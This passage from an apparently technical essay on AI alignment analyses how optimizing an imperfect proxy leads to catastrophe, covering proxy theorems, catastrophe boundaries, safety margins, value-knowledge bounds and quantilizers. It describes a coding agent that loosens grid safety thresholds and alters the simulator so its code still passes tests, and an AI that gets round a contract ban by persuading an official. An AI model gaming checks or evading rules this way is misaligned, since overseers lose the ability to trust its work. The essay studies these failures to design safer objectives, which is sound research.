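A second theorem gives conditions for unlimited harm. For any level of utility, however low, maximizing the proxy ends at or below that level if an omitted thing can fall far enough. The theorem also requires that, for every u, the possible states with utility of at least u form a compact set. Roughly, this means that moving far enough in any direction either makes the world impossible or lowers its utility below u. Diminishing returns can produce this, if each further unit of a thing adds less and less utility for the resources it uses.

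A list of forbidden outcomes adds a set of floors to this model. A rule that no household may go without drinking water raises the lowest permitted value of one thing from its physical minimum to the level in the rule. The AI still drives that thing down to its floor, and it drives anything without a rule down to its physical minimum. In this model, a list therefore prevents disaster only if it includes a floor for everything outside the proxy that could fall disastrously far. The designers need to know what the L things are, but not how people would trade them off against each other. They also have to check the floors together, because a region might be able to cope with the lowest tolerable river level or the lowest tolerable farm income, but not both at once.

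Including all L attributes in the goal without setting floors is not enough either. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) finds conditions under which a proxy that includes every attribute still leads to catastrophe because it gets the trade-offs wrong. In its example, the possible states form a diamond, with people's best and worst states at opposite corners. A proxy that puts too much weight on one of the two attributes can select the worst state.

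Reviewers for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that published Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper, accepted the proofs but questioned how much they explain. One wrote that the paper's assumptions, that utility and cost rise with every attribute, are "doing a lot of work". The same reviewer paraphrased the second theorem as something close to a tautology: going arbitrarily far must do arbitrarily great harm unless one can go arbitrarily far without it. Another reviewer objected that AI agents are built for specific tasks and would be for the foreseeable future, but general-purpose agents have since made that objection much weaker.

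The assumption about costs implies that an AI can always turn a loss in something omitted into a gain in the proxy, which may not hold in practice. If killing the fish in the region's river saves no water, the AI has no reason to kill them, but it also has no reason to protect them. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) proves a related result for language models. If two actions are equally good under the training reward and one is better under a part of the true reward that the designers left out, a model that settles on the other action does strictly worse by the true reward. For example, a model rewarded only for correct answers may ignore instructions about how to present them. When an omitted value doesn't compete with the proxy, the AI neglects it, which is usually less dangerous than a search that gains from damaging it.

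### When the result is worse than doing nothing

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth argues that compactness is the wrong condition for harm, partly because it is too weak to imply that maximizing the proxy makes things worse than they are now. In his example, people value happiness x and beauty y equally, and resources limit them to states where 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. Neither can fall below zero. The proxy counts only happiness, so the AI ends with about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty. If the world started with 3 units of each, the total falls from 6 to 4.25. If it started with 2 of each, the total rises slightly, from 4 to 4.25. Compactness holds in both cases, but the total rises in the second because the world started with less and beauty could not fall below zero.

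Compactness is also too strong, because it excludes any utility function with a lowest possible value. Maximizing a proxy can do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

Neth proposes two other conditions. *Minimal Balance* holds if the best possible state keeps at least one omitted thing above its minimum. Maximizing the proxy then misses the best state, though it may still improve on the present. *Actual Balance* holds if some omitted thing is above its minimum today and every possible state with that thing at its minimum is worse than the present one. Under this condition, maximizing the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than if they had done nothing.

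Actual Balance is a useful test for what a catastrophe list has to include. The region's population passes the test because no saving of water could make an empty region better than the present one, while the height of the grass in public parks fails it. But the condition only concerns where the optimization ends and, as Neth acknowledges, does not determine how soon the harm begins.

The model also measures the benefit of value knowledge. In the happiness example, the best possible state has a total of about 6.64, so an AI with the true utility function would do about 2.4 units better than one with the proxy. Finding and using the true function is worth it if the effort lowers utility by less than that gain.

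### Limiting impact and updating the proxy

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyze two remedies. The first requires the AI to leave everything the proxy omits exactly as it is. If the proxy also values the J named things correctly, given the present level of everything else, any gain in the proxy is an equal gain in true utility. But the AI has to hold constant a large set of things that nobody has listed. A NeurIPS reviewer added that the remedy can do harm in a world that changes by itself. For example, if a tree is growing and its height is not in the proxy, the AI would have to keep cutting it back.

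The other remedy lets people replace the proxy or switch the AI off at regular intervals. This doesn't guarantee safety by itself, because an AI could destroy a great deal of something the proxy omits for a tiny gain in the proxy before anyone reacts. In the worst case, the best policy is to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient AI, which reduces omitted things only to put the freed resources into the proxy. People then choose the J things with the highest *sensitivity*, which is the extra utility from a little more of a thing divided by the extra resources it uses. At the start of the recommendation example, sensitivity is 0.5 for revenue and engagement and about 0.07 for diversity and well-being, so the designers should begin with revenue and engagement. The AI then improves the total until all four things reach 5 and their sensitivities are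 equal, at which point the designers have to stop it.

This guarantee holds only if the AI changes the world slowly compared with how fast people respond. Combining the two remedies gives a stronger result. If the proxy always contains the most and the least sensitive thing and the AI holds everything else constant, the process converges on the best possible state.

But calculating sensitivities requires the true utility function, and designers who had that could simply give it to the AI. Both a reviewer and Neth make this objection. Neth considers a less demanding version, in which people only have to notice when things are getting worse and stop the AI. This avoids lasting harm if the AI lets people switch it off, the damage shows quickly, and people can tell whether the AI caused it. *Take Goodhart Seriously* argues that nobody can locate the point where a proxy breaks down in advance,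 so the authority might discover that point only after passing it. Updating the proxy supplies value knowledge in stages, and Marklund and colleagues derive a lower bound on how much value knowledge a good result requires.

### Safety margins

The designers can leave a safety margin by forbidding doubtful cases too, so they don't have to draw the boundary exactly. This would rule out some good plans, but losing those harms the region less than losing the aquifer.

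For a single known quantity, such a margin can be small. Suppose the hydrologists' estimate of safe pumping has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 5 million cubic meters. A limit set at the estimate has a 50% chance of being too high. Lowering it by 10 million reduces that probability to 2.3%, and lowering it by 15 million reduces it to 0.13%. This protection holds under stronger optimization because the AI cannot pump more than the limit, however many plans it compares.

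A target with many limits needs wider margins, since a strong search will push against every limit that constrains it. With 1,000 independent limits and margins of three standard deviations, there is a 74% chance that at least one limit is too loose. With margins of five standard deviations, the chance is about 0.03%. Wider margins can therefore offset the added risk of a long list, provided that the errors follow a bell curve.

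The forbidden region can also be simple when the good is complex. The authority can know that people don't want to run out of water without knowing whether they prefer orchards or golf courses. Arbital's counterexample is that "poisonous" is a single word, but the set of poisonous molecules is extremely complicated. However, a boundary can enclose that set without following its outline. A cook who uses only ingredients that people have eaten for generations avoids nearly all poisons without knowing any chemistry.

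*Conservative concept* develops this idea for AI. A learner that sees 3, 5, 13 and 19 as examples of a concept could infer "all odd numbers" or the narrower "all prime numbers between 3 and 19". A conservative learner looks for a simple rule that permits as little as possible. The entry's example is an AI that has to make a safe burrito. If designers show it a burrito poisoned with botulinum toxin, it may still not learn to avoid ricin, and adding a ricin example may not teach it to avoid radioactive iodine. A narrow concept based on safe burritos could exclude all three even if no one had thought of them. In a discussion on Arbital, Yudkowsky suggested that generalizing cautiously from sample burritos is much simpler than defining an ideal criterion, which would have to cover every poison people could detect with enough computing power.

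A margin around known harms works when distance from those harms tracks danger, as with pumping rates and drug doses, where less is reliably safer beyond a certain point. It does not work for new kinds of harm. The plan that empties the region is far from breaking any rule on the authority's original list. If the authority widened its margin by guaranteeing each household twice as much drinking water, that plan would still comply, because no households would remain. Its advantage would also grow, since the plans that keep people in the region would use more water and score worse.

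Measuring distance from known good plans deals with this case, because no ordinary water plan has emptied a region. But it also rules out good plans that are new, and someone must decide what counts as similar. A plan that raises water prices by 5% a year for forty years looks ordinary in any single year but ends with prices seven times as high. *Conservative concept* warns that a narrow concept may still contain some dangerous cases, and that enough optimization could find them.

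### Value fragility

The expectation that small errors lead to disaster rests on a broader idea called *value fragility*, which the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes as the claim that extreme optimization for slightly wrong values tends to produce a worthless or horrible world. People draw this lesson from Yudkowsky's argument that human value has several dimensions and that losing just one of them could leave the future with almost no value. For example, an AI with every human value except boredom might replay a single excellent experience forever.

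The closest thing to a formal argument that Carlsmith has found is extremal Goodhart. If we can't infer anything about an outcome's true value from its having the highest score on slightly wrong values, we should expect it to be only as good as a random outcome. A random arrangement of matter would contain no people, so this is worse than the fall to the average that Kwa and colleagues proved. Their average was over the base distribution, and if that consists of plans from experienced water managers, the average plan is harmless.

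Carlsmith does not consider the argument conclusive, because it leaves open when and why the link between the two sets of values fails. Carlsmith also cites the researcher Katja Grace's observation that Yudkowsky's examples of slight differences are rather specific. Each removes an entire ingredient of value, which is a larger change than getting an ingredient's details slightly wrong.

How hard an AI has to optimize before this matters depends on how wrong its values are. Paperclips are so far from human values that even a mild pursuit of them produces little that people care about. Carlsmith's contrasting example is an AI that tries to be helpful, harmless and honest but has slightly wrong concepts of all three. If it pursued them mildly, or chose from a limited set of options, it would often act much as it would with the correct concepts. Its optimization would have to be somewhat extreme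 to break that correlation, and Carlsmith leaves open how extreme, and for which differences in values.

In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith grants that if an AI optimizes extremely hard for long-term goals that are not exactly right, the result is a nearly worthless world. But he thinks developers should aim for AI that follows instructions safely, which tolerates more error. Such an AI mainly needs a motivation to reject certain actions, such as seizing power or resisting shutdown, whatever they might achieve. This motivation can be quite unlike a human one, as long as it leads to safe behavior in the dangerous situations the AI actually meets. Similarly, image classifiers can still be reliable enough to use even though they can be fooled by odd inputs that would not fool people.

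This moves the boundary from outcomes to actions, but Carlsmith concedes that it does not remove the nearest-unblocked-strategy problem. If the AI also has some long-term goal, it may find a way to go rogue that its scruples allow. For instance, if the water authority forbade its AI to sign contracts, the AI could persuade an official to sign them.

### Is avoiding catastrophe a fragile value?

Carlsmith makes an exception for values that are mainly about avoiding bad things. Someone who cares only about preventing suffering would have little objection to a universe full of paperclips, staples or rocks, because none of them suffer. Most directions in which an AI might push the world do not lead to suffering, so that person would probably find even a badly mistaken goal acceptable.

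Only some kinds of catastrophe are absent from almost every possible arrangement of the world. A pollutant in the water supply is the presence of something bad, and almost every arrangement is free of it. A drained aquifer or an empty region is the loss of something good, which almost every arrangement also lacks. Human extinction is also a loss, and most people would consider a universe of rocks a catastrophe. The easiest way to satisfy a list that contains only bad things to prevent may be a world with no people.

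Preserving something is still less demanding than maximizing it. Carlsmith notes that the goal of making at least one paperclip is not fragile, since an AI that makes as many as possible also meets it. Similarly, an AI could pursue many goals and still leave the region's people with enough water and land to continue their lives. The designers would have to make preservation a limit on the AI's goal, because an AI that maximized preservation would go to extremes again. *Edge instantiation* gives the example of an AI that makes people as safe as possible and leaves them no freedom.

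The designers also have to describe what the AI should preserve. If the inhabitants only have to stay alive, the AI could keep them sedated, and it could satisfy a rule that they must remain in the region by locking them in. To exclude such plans, the designers have to specify which features of people's present lives must survive, which takes much more value knowledge than writing a short list of disasters.

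## How much information a safe objective needs

Marklund and colleagues derive a minimum for how much information about the true values it takes to describe what an AI must preserve. They consider the hardest case, an agent that knows its environment perfectly and always picks the policy with the highest expected proxy score, and conclude that a safe proxy then needs a prohibitive number of bits. But the minimum depends on the inputs to their theorem, and for some plausible inputs it is less than a megabyte.

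### A proxy fixed in advance

In the model, a *policy* is a complete way of acting and an *outcome* is everything that follows from it. The *environment* gives the probability of each outcome under each policy. The true reward assigns every outcome a number between −1 and 1, but the agent receives a proxy reward instead.

The proxy depends only on outcomes, not on how the agent brought them about. Marklund and colleagues call such objectives consequentialist. The model doesn't cover training an AI to imitate people's actions, because that training is based on the actions themselves.

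The designer also has to choose the proxy before the agent learns about the environment. The water authority would write its target without knowing whether the next decade will be dry, which farms will close, or what new sources of water the agent will discover. The agent then learns all of this and chooses the policy that scores best.

### Two baselines and a threshold

The model defines catastrophe using two kinds of ignorance. One is that of an uninformed policy, which contains no information about the environment or the true reward, such as an untrained neural network controlling a humanoid robot. The robot falls over and lies there, and the world continues as before. The best expected performance of any such policy is the contemporary value, V₀.

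The other is an uninformed goal in the hands of a fully capable agent. Suppose a superintelligent robot maximizes the output of an untrained network that turns camera images into scores. It would do everything it could to produce high-scoring images, and the resulting world might look nothing like the present one. The average true reward from optimizing the best uninformed goal is the *primordial value*, V̄, and the standard deviation of that reward is σ̄. Marklund and colleagues expect both to be close to zero and V₀ to be much higher. In their model, only a competent agent can cause a catastrophe, because an agent that knows nothing about the world cannot do much damage to it.

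The catastrophe threshold, V†, can be anywhere from V̄ + σ̄/2 to V₀. It is a lenient standard because it applies to average performance. An agent that achieves a true reward of 0.9 in 99% of cases and −1 in the rest averages 0.88, so it would pass a threshold of 0.5 despite a 1% chance of the worst possible outcome.

### The lower bound

Theorem 1 states that if the agent's average performance is at least V†, then

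I(r*; r̂) ≥ (1/p_att) × d_KL(Bern(V†) ‖ Bern(V̄ + σ̄/2)).

The left side is the mutual information between the true reward r* and the proxy r̂. The *attainability* of an outcome is the highest probability with which an agent that knows the environment could bring it about, averaged over the environments that might turn out to be the real one. The symbol p_att stands for the attainability of the most attainable outcome. Bern(x) is a coin that lands heads with probability x, and d_KL is the KL divergence between two such coins:

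d_KL(Bern(a) ‖ Bern(b)) = a log₂(a/b) + (1 − a) log₂((1 − a)/(1 − b)).

The term σ̄/2 is there because true rewards can be negative. The proof replaces negative rewards with zero, which raises the average reward by at most σ̄/2.

Suppose V† is 0.5 and V̄ + σ̄/2 is 0.01. The KL factor is then 0.5 × log₂(50) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.99), or 2.82 − 0.49 = 2.33 bits. If the most attainable outcome has an attainability of 0.01, the proxy needs at least 233 bits. If its attainability is one in a million, the minimum is about 2.3 million bits, or just under 300 kilobytes.

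A toy version of the proof shows why the two factors multiply. Suppose one outcome in 100 is safe and has a true reward of 1, while all others have a true reward of 0. Each outcome also gets one of 100 labels at random. The environment then draws one label, and the agent can attain only outcomes with that label. The agent chooses whichever of these has the highest proxy score.

The designer does not know which label the environment will draw. To reach an average reward of 0.5, the proxy therefore has to rank a safe outcome first in about half of the 100 groups. A proxy with no information would do so in 1% of them. Raising the chance from 1% to 50% takes at least 2.33 bits per group. Since the rewards are independent, knowledge about one group doesn't help with the others, and all 100 groups together take at least 233 bits. Concentrating the information on a few groups doesn't lower this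 total, because each further increase in a group's success rate takes more bits than the last.

In this toy model, the bound is close to the amount of information that is sufficient. The designer could list 69 safe outcomes and score everything else zero. There is a 50% chance that at least one of the 69 is attainable, and writing the list takes about 560 bits.

### What would make the requirement prohibitive

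The table holds the KL factor at 2.33 bits and varies attainability. The last column assumes that one annotator works 2,000 hours a year and makes a comparison every ten seconds, and that each comparison provides a full bit.

| Attainability | Minimum information | File size | Labelling time for one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 233 bits | 29 bytes | 39 minutes |
| 1 in a million | 2.33 million bits | 291 kilobytes | 3.2 years |
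| 1 in a billion | 2.33 billion bits | 291 megabytes | 3,200 years |
| 1 in a trillion | 2.33 trillion bits | 291 gigabytes | 3.2 million years |

Existing data sets are large enough for the second row. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on 26 million preference pairs, which could carry up to 26 million bits. But only about a million pairs came from the stage that involved human annotators, and even there language models supplied many of the labels. A comparison also carries less than a bit when the answer is predictable or the annotator makes mistakes. However, reward models also get information from outside the comparisons, because they usually start from a language model trained on a vast amount of human writing, which is also evidence of what people value.

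The proxy also has to fit into the system that stores it. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) estimates that GPT-style models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. By that estimate, a reward model with 8 billion parameters, the size of the largest that Liu and colleagues trained, could hold about 29 billion bits, twelve times the requirement in the third row. A real model, however, also uses its capacity for grammar, facts and other things. At one in a trillion, direct labelling is infeasible, and the proxy would need about 650 billion parameters for human values alone.

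The other inputs matter much less. Raising V† from 0.5 to 0.99 raises the KL factor from 2.33 to 6.5 bits. With V† at 0.5, lowering V̄ + σ̄/2 from 0.01 to one in a million raises it to about 9 bits. Reaching even 1,000 bits would require V̄ + σ̄/2 to be around 10⁻⁶⁰³. The requirement is therefore prohibitive only if attainability is extremely low or safe outcomes are vanishingly rare.

### The coding agent

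Marklund and colleagues argue that both conditions hold for the coding agent that maintains an energy grid's software. Each outcome is a full record of the future, including users' requests, incoming data and logs. They suggest that specifying one record might take terabytes. Any particular record is very unlikely to be attainable, so the designer needs a contingency plan that lists perhaps millions or billions of safe records, which would take millions or billions of terabytes in total.

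The figure for attainability corresponds to the second and third rows of the table, which are within reach. The astronomical total comes from the terabytes, where the example is weaker. On the paper's own interpretation, the KL factor grows with the number of bits needed to identify a safe outcome, which depends on how rare safe outcomes are, not on the length of a record. If one record in a thousand is safe, identifying a safe one takes about 10 bits, however long the record is. For the KL factor to reach a terabyte, V̄ + σ̄/2 would have to be about 2 to the power of minus 16 trillion.

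Such a number could be defended, because nearly every possible string of bytes is gibberish, which a working grid doesn't produce. But much of what separates a plausible record from a random string is knowledge of physics, software and language. The agent learns this by studying the world, so the designer doesn't have to supply it as value knowledge. The theorem can't account for this distinction because it assumes that the set of attainable outcomes carries no information about which outcomes are good.

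The catastrophe in the example also happens differently from the one in the theorem. Most outages on the grid are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds to reduce outages and changes the simulator so that its code still passes the tests. This makes a serious blackout much more likely. The example is a convincing case of a search exploiting an error in a sensible proxy, but it isn't evidence that safe outcomes are rare among attainable ones or that describing them takes terabytes.

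### When similar outcomes share a value

Theorem 1 assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent. Under this assumption, learning that it is bad to empty the region by closing its factories would teach the authority nothing about doing so by closing its schools. Real value knowledge generalizes far better than that. However, *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* points out that a learned reward can still be far off in situations that its training data hardly covers.

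Theorem 2 allows a limited form of generalization by dividing the outcomes into known cells. All outcomes in a cell have the same true reward, and rewards are independent across cells. The bound keeps its form, but p_att now refers to the most attainable cell, where attaining a cell means bringing about any outcome in it.

Marklund and colleagues doubt that this reduces the requirement much, because they think similar outcomes are about equally attainable. If the outcomes in a cell are either all attainable or all unattainable, a cell is no easier to attain than a single outcome, and a factor of a million remains unchanged.

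The bound is much smaller under the opposite assumption, that each outcome is attainable independently of the rest. Suppose a cell contains a million outcomes, each with a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. The chance that at least one is attainable is then 63%. The attainability factor drops from a million to 1.6, and the bound drops from 2.3 million bits to fewer than four.

This second assumption seems closer to the truth for most differences between records. For example, two futures of the grid may differ only in how a user words a request. The agent can't choose which of them happens, but it can keep the grid stable in both. Similarly, many water plans can keep the aquifer near its present level whatever the weather, though none can ensure that exactly 612 millimeters of rain will fall in the third year.

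But a designer cannot make the cells as large as that suggests, because every outcome in a cell must be equally good. For example, "the aquifer stays near its present level" includes futures in which no one lives in the region. The designer has to shrink the cells until none of them mixes good and bad outcomes, and smaller cells are harder to attain. The number of bits a safe proxy needs therefore depends largely on how finely human values divide the attainable futures, which neither theorem establishes.

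The futures in which the agent stays switched off and people carry on as before might form a fairly large cell that is uniform enough. An agent can almost always attain this cell, and its value is about V₀, which meets any permitted threshold. If the designer can describe the cell, the bound falls to a few bits, but the resulting AI would be safe and useless. The theorem gives the minimum information needed to avoid catastrophe. An AI that improves on the present needs a proxy that also distinguishes better futures from ordinary ones.

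### Excluding harms or identifying safe outcomes

The assumption that matters most for a catastrophe boundary is that most outcomes are bad. Suppose instead that only 1,000 of a million attainable outcomes are catastrophic, and that the designer lists 900 of them as forbidden. The other 100 remain among the 999,100 permitted outcomes, so an agent whose goal is unrelated to human values would reach one of them about 0.01% of the time.

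Now suppose that 999,000 outcomes are catastrophic and 1,000 are safe. A list that forbids 900,000 catastrophes, a thousand times as many as before, still leaves the same agent with a 99% chance of catastrophe. To reduce the risk to one half, the list has to forbid 998,000 outcomes. That takes about 9,400 bits of information about which outcomes are safe, whereas identifying a single safe outcome takes about 10 bits.

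Excluding known harms can therefore work when harms are rare among the outcomes an agent can attain, but when safe outcomes are rare, the designer has to specify which outcomes are safe. Theorem 1 covers only the case where safe outcomes are rare. If 1% of outcomes were catastrophic, with a reward of 0, and the rest had a reward of 1, V̄ + σ̄/2 would be 1.04. This is higher than any possible reward, so no threshold would satisfy the theorem's conditions.

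If the harms the list misses score highest, the list fails no matter how rare they are. In the first case, a maximizer would then pick one of the 100 missed catastrophes every time.

Increasing an agent's strength has two opposite effects on the bound. A stronger agent has more policies to choose from, so attainability can only rise, which lowers the bound. An agent that could bring about anything would need to know only one safe outcome. But outcomes that only a strong agent can attain may be mostly bad, like the random robot's rearranged world, and adding them to the model would lower V̄. Each tenfold fall in V̄ + σ̄/2 adds about 1.7 bits to the KL factor when V† is 0.5. The formula therefore does not imply that the knowledge a safe proxy needs always grows with the agent's power.

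A separate bound is more hopeful because it grows slowly as the required precision increases. In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2026) considers N agents, including people, who must agree on M objectives to within an error ε. In the worst case, the number of bits they must exchange grows at least in proportion to M × N² × log(1/ε). Having ten times as many objectives multiplies this bound by ten, while cutting the error from 1% to 0.1% multiplies it by only 1.5. The bound holds even if the agents have unlimited computing power, but it concerns only agreement, which does not guarantee safety once an AI optimizes the agreed objectives.

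Nayebi recommends choosing a small set of objectives that people can agree on and concentrating tests on the situations most relevant to safety. Uniform testing would miss rare disasters, because agents that learn about one another by sampling may need a number of samples that grows exponentially with the number of possible situations. This advice resembles the idea of a catastrophe boundary, and it also requires someone to know roughly where the dangerous situations are.

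### The right bits

A proxy can also contain plenty of information and still fail, because the theorem gives a necessary amount, not a sufficient one. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives an example with three states. For the water authority, these could be ordinary service, worth 0 per week, digging up a street, worth -1, and completing a major repair, worth 100. In each week of ordinary service, the agent has a 1% chance of getting the opportunity to dig. After digging, it can complete the repair the next week, and the system then returns to ordinary service.

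Under the best policy, the agent digs and then repairs. A full cycle lasts 102 weeks on average and brings a net reward of 99, or 0.97 per week. Suppose the proxy is correct for two of the states but gives digging a score of 5 instead of −1. The same cycle would then score about 1.03 proxy points per week, while digging forever would score 5. The agent therefore digs forever and gets a true reward of −1 per week, the worst possible result.

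This kind of error can arise from ordinary preference data. People choose to dig up a street because they expect a repair, but a standard reward-learning method may treat the choice as a sign that they like digging. Marklund and colleagues prove that in one such setting the method confuses means with ends no matter how many comparisons it receives. Two million more labels of the same kind would bring the file up to the required size but would not make the proxy safe.

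### Goldilocks' law

With a modest amount of value knowledge, the remaining option is to weaken the optimization. Theorem 3 in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, which its authors call Goldilocks' law, shows that this can produce something useful. The agent starts from P₀, an even mixture of the best uninformed policies, and chooses a new mixture P that maximizes

λ × (expected proxy reward) − d_KL(P ‖ P₀).

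The number λ is the optimization pressure. At λ = 0 the agent stays at P₀, and as λ grows it shifts toward policies with higher expected proxy reward. The solution multiplies each policy's starting probability by e^(λ × its expected proxy reward) and rescales the results so they add up to 1.

By the theorem, for any information budget K above zero, there is a proxy with at most K bits and a pressure λ above zero at which average performance exceeds V₀. The only condition is that some policies in the starting mixture sometimes turn out better than others.

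The proxy in the proof is the true reward multiplied by a small fraction η, plus independent, normally distributed noise. Making η small enough makes the information in the proxy about the true reward arbitrarily small. As λ rises from zero, average true performance initially increases at a rate of η times the variance in true performance among the starting policies. This rate is positive, so a small enough increase in λ must improve average performance.

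The improvement this guarantees can be tiny. Suppose two starting policies are worth 0.4 and 0.6 in the actual environment, with a variance of 0.01. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.1, average performance rises from 0.5 to about 0.5001. The KL divergence from the starting mixture is about 0.004 bits, far less optimization than picking the better of two samples.

Theorem 3 therefore proves that some useful optimization strength exists, but it does not determine how much is best or where more starts to do harm. It also shows only that a suitable proxy exists, and the errors in a real proxy may not be independent of the true values. Theorem 1 covers the case of unlimited optimization. Neither theorem shows how safe strength depends on value knowledge when optimization is limited, so a designer with a proxy of two million bits could not use them to calculate how hard to let an AI search.

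It is also unclear where present systems would lie on such a curve. Marklund and colleagues write that their results apply to any objective that industrial AI development produces. But they acknowledge that developers usually stop training early and freeze the model, and that the frozen model does not explicitly maximize an objective when in use. They leave open when such a model is safe.

### Learning preferences during operation

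Limiting optimization also limits what an AI can achieve, so Marklund and colleagues suggest a second remedy, in which the agent keeps learning what people want while it works. The designer can give feedback on its actions, the agent can ask about outcomes it is unsure of, and it may find evidence of people's preferences in its surroundings.

In the toy model, the designer needs far fewer bits if they can wait to send the message until the agent has found out which label is attainable. Only one group of outcomes then matters, so the attainability factor disappears. Most of the bits required by Theorem 1 are there to prepare for situations that never occur. The minimum falls from 233 bits to 2.33, or from 2.3 million bits to the same 2.33 when attainability is one in a million.

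*The Specification Trap* (2025) also argues that the weakness comes from fixing the target, not from trying to align AI with human values. In its account, a closed specification defines a fixed region that optimization can escape.

The saving depends on the AI asking the right question before it acts. If it asks whether farms may change their water source, an official who doesn't know about the aquifer may well agree. The AI also keeps optimizing an imperfect proxy between updates, which is why Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's guarantee for updating requires the AI to change the world slowly. Marklund and colleagues leave the question of when continual updating prevents catastrophe to future work.

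Evidence suggests that continual learning uses human labels more efficiently. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 9 billion parameters, updating both it and its reward model after every batch of 64 comparisons. The reward model also estimated its own uncertainty, and the system used these estimates to choose which responses to compare. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, it performed as well as a conventional method did with 200,000 comparisons of responses from the original model. Asghari and colleagues extrapolate that a million comparisons with their method would match a billion with the conventional one.

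A larger reward model, itself trained on human feedback, made these comparisons in place of people. It also evaluated the trained model by its win rate, which is how often the reward model scored its answers above the original model's. Rare disasters barely affect this win rate. If one answer in a million were catastrophic, correcting it would raise the win rate by at most one part in a million.

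## Quantilizers and the precision a boundary must have

Goldilocks' law guarantees that a little optimization can help, but it doesn't let a designer calculate how much is safe. For quantilizers, a one-line formula makes this possible by relating the strength of the search to how rare missed catastrophes must be. The formula holds wherever those catastrophes rank by score.

### The quantilizer and its bound

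Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, proposed the quantilizer in a paper for a 2016 workshop. The designer supplies a base distribution of actions, a utility function that scores them, and a fraction q between 0 and 1. The quantilizer ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the top fraction q of the base distribution, and picks one of those at random, with the same relative probabilities as in the base. If q is 1, it imitates the base. As q approaches 0, it becomes a maximizer over whatever actions the base can produce. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which summarizes Taylor's work, the base could weight each action by how likely a person is to take it, which would make the quantilizer a compromise between a person and a maximizer.

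Let p(a) be the probability of action a under the base, and P(a) its probability under the quantilizer. Selection multiplies the probability of each action it keeps by 1/q and drops the others, so P(a) is never more than p(a)/q. (If an action lies on the border of the top fraction, its probability rises by less.) Now suppose each action has a hidden cost c(a), zero or positive, that the utility function leaves out. Then

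Σ P(a)·c(a) ≤ Σ (p(a)/q)·c(a) = (1/q) × Σ p(a)·c(a).

The quantilizer's expected cost is therefore at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. With q = 0.1 it is at most ten times as high, and with q = 0.01 at most a hundred times. The designer needs to know only that actions drawn from the base distribution rarely incur the hidden cost, not what that cost is.

### The adversary

The quantilizer is also the best strategy against an adversary that knows the agent's strategy and can invent any hidden cost whose average over the base distribution is at most k. The adversary will put the entire cost on the action whose probability the agent has raised most relative to the base distribution. If the agent has made that action 50 times as likely, the agent's expected cost is 50k.

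Against this adversary, only the largest increase in any action's probability matters. An agent that accepts an increase by a factor of up to 1/q for one action loses nothing by accepting it for others too. It should therefore raise the probability of the highest-utility action to p(a)/q, then that of the next highest, until the probabilities add up to 1. A quantilizer does this, so no other strategy with the same guarantee has a higher expected utility.

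A maximizer that picks a one-in-a-billion plan with certainty makes that plan a billion times as likely, so the expected loss can reach a billion times k. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, points out that a bonus for imitating people doesn't solve this. An agent that maximizes a weighted sum of score and imitation may still settle on a single action, and if the actions form a continuum, the possible loss has no limit. The forum post *Renyi divergence as a secondary objective* derives an approximate quantilizer by penalizing the logarithm of the largest factor by which any action becomes more likely. A KL penalty restrains only the average logarithm of that factor.

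This precaution is sensible even if nobody is plotting against the water authority. The designers don't know where the hidden harms are, and because of Goodhart's curse, a search for high scores tends to find them.

### The rule for missed catastrophes

To apply the bound to a catastrophe boundary, let the cost be 1 for a missed catastrophe and 0 for anything else. The expected cost is then simply the probability of a catastrophe. Forbidden plans get the lowest possible score, so the quantilizer never picks one as long as at least a fraction q of the base is permitted. If missed catastrophes make up a share m of the base plans, the quantilizer's risk is at most m/q. To keep the risk below a tolerated level R, the designer therefore needs

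m ≤ R·q.

Each extra bit of selection halves q and so halves the permitted m. Suppose one base plan in a million is a missed catastrophe. With q = 0.01, the risk is at most 1 in 10,000. With q equal to one in a million, the bound is 1, which guarantees nothing, because the quantilizer might keep only the catastrophes. Demski gives the same formula in *Recursive Quantilizers II* and notes that the chance of catastrophe grows exactly in proportion to the optimization.

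The table shows the permitted share for a tolerated risk of 1 in 10,000. The last column gives the number of randomly chosen base plans that testers would have to check, without finding a missed catastrophe, to be 95% confident that the share is low enough. This number is about 3/m.

| Selection (bits) | Fraction kept, q | Permitted share of missed catastrophes, m | Random plans to check |
|---|---|---|---|
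| 0 | 1 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 6.6 | 1 in 100 | 1 in a million | 3 million |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 1 in 10 million | 31 million |
| 20 | 1 in a million | 1 in 10 billion | 31 billion |
| 40 | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 11 quadrillion | 33 quadrillion |

A low m can come from the base, the boundary, or both. If one in 1,000 of the managers' plans is catastrophic, then at q = 0.01 the boundary can miss one catastrophic plan in 1,000, but at 20 bits it can miss only about one in 10 million. If only one plan in a million is catastrophic, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 meets the tolerated risk without any boundary.

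All these figures describe the worst case, in which every missed catastrophe ranks in the top fraction q. If only a share t of the missed catastrophes ranks there, the risk is m·t/q. When missed catastrophes score no better than other plans, t equals q and the risk stays at m however strong the selection is. If half of the missed catastrophes rank in the top 1%, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 has a risk of 50m. Demski and Garrabrant compare the favorable case to a large heap of apples with one rotten apple, where a random pick is very likely safe. The plans that drain the aquifer are closer to the worst case because they score well.

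Testers can avoid most of the labelling in the table's last column by checking only the plans the quantilizer selects. If they examine 30,000 selected plans and find no catastrophe, they can be 95% confident that the risk is below 1 in 10,000, whatever q is. The system still has to generate 30,000/q base plans. This method works only if testers can recognize a catastrophic plan.

### What rare achievements require

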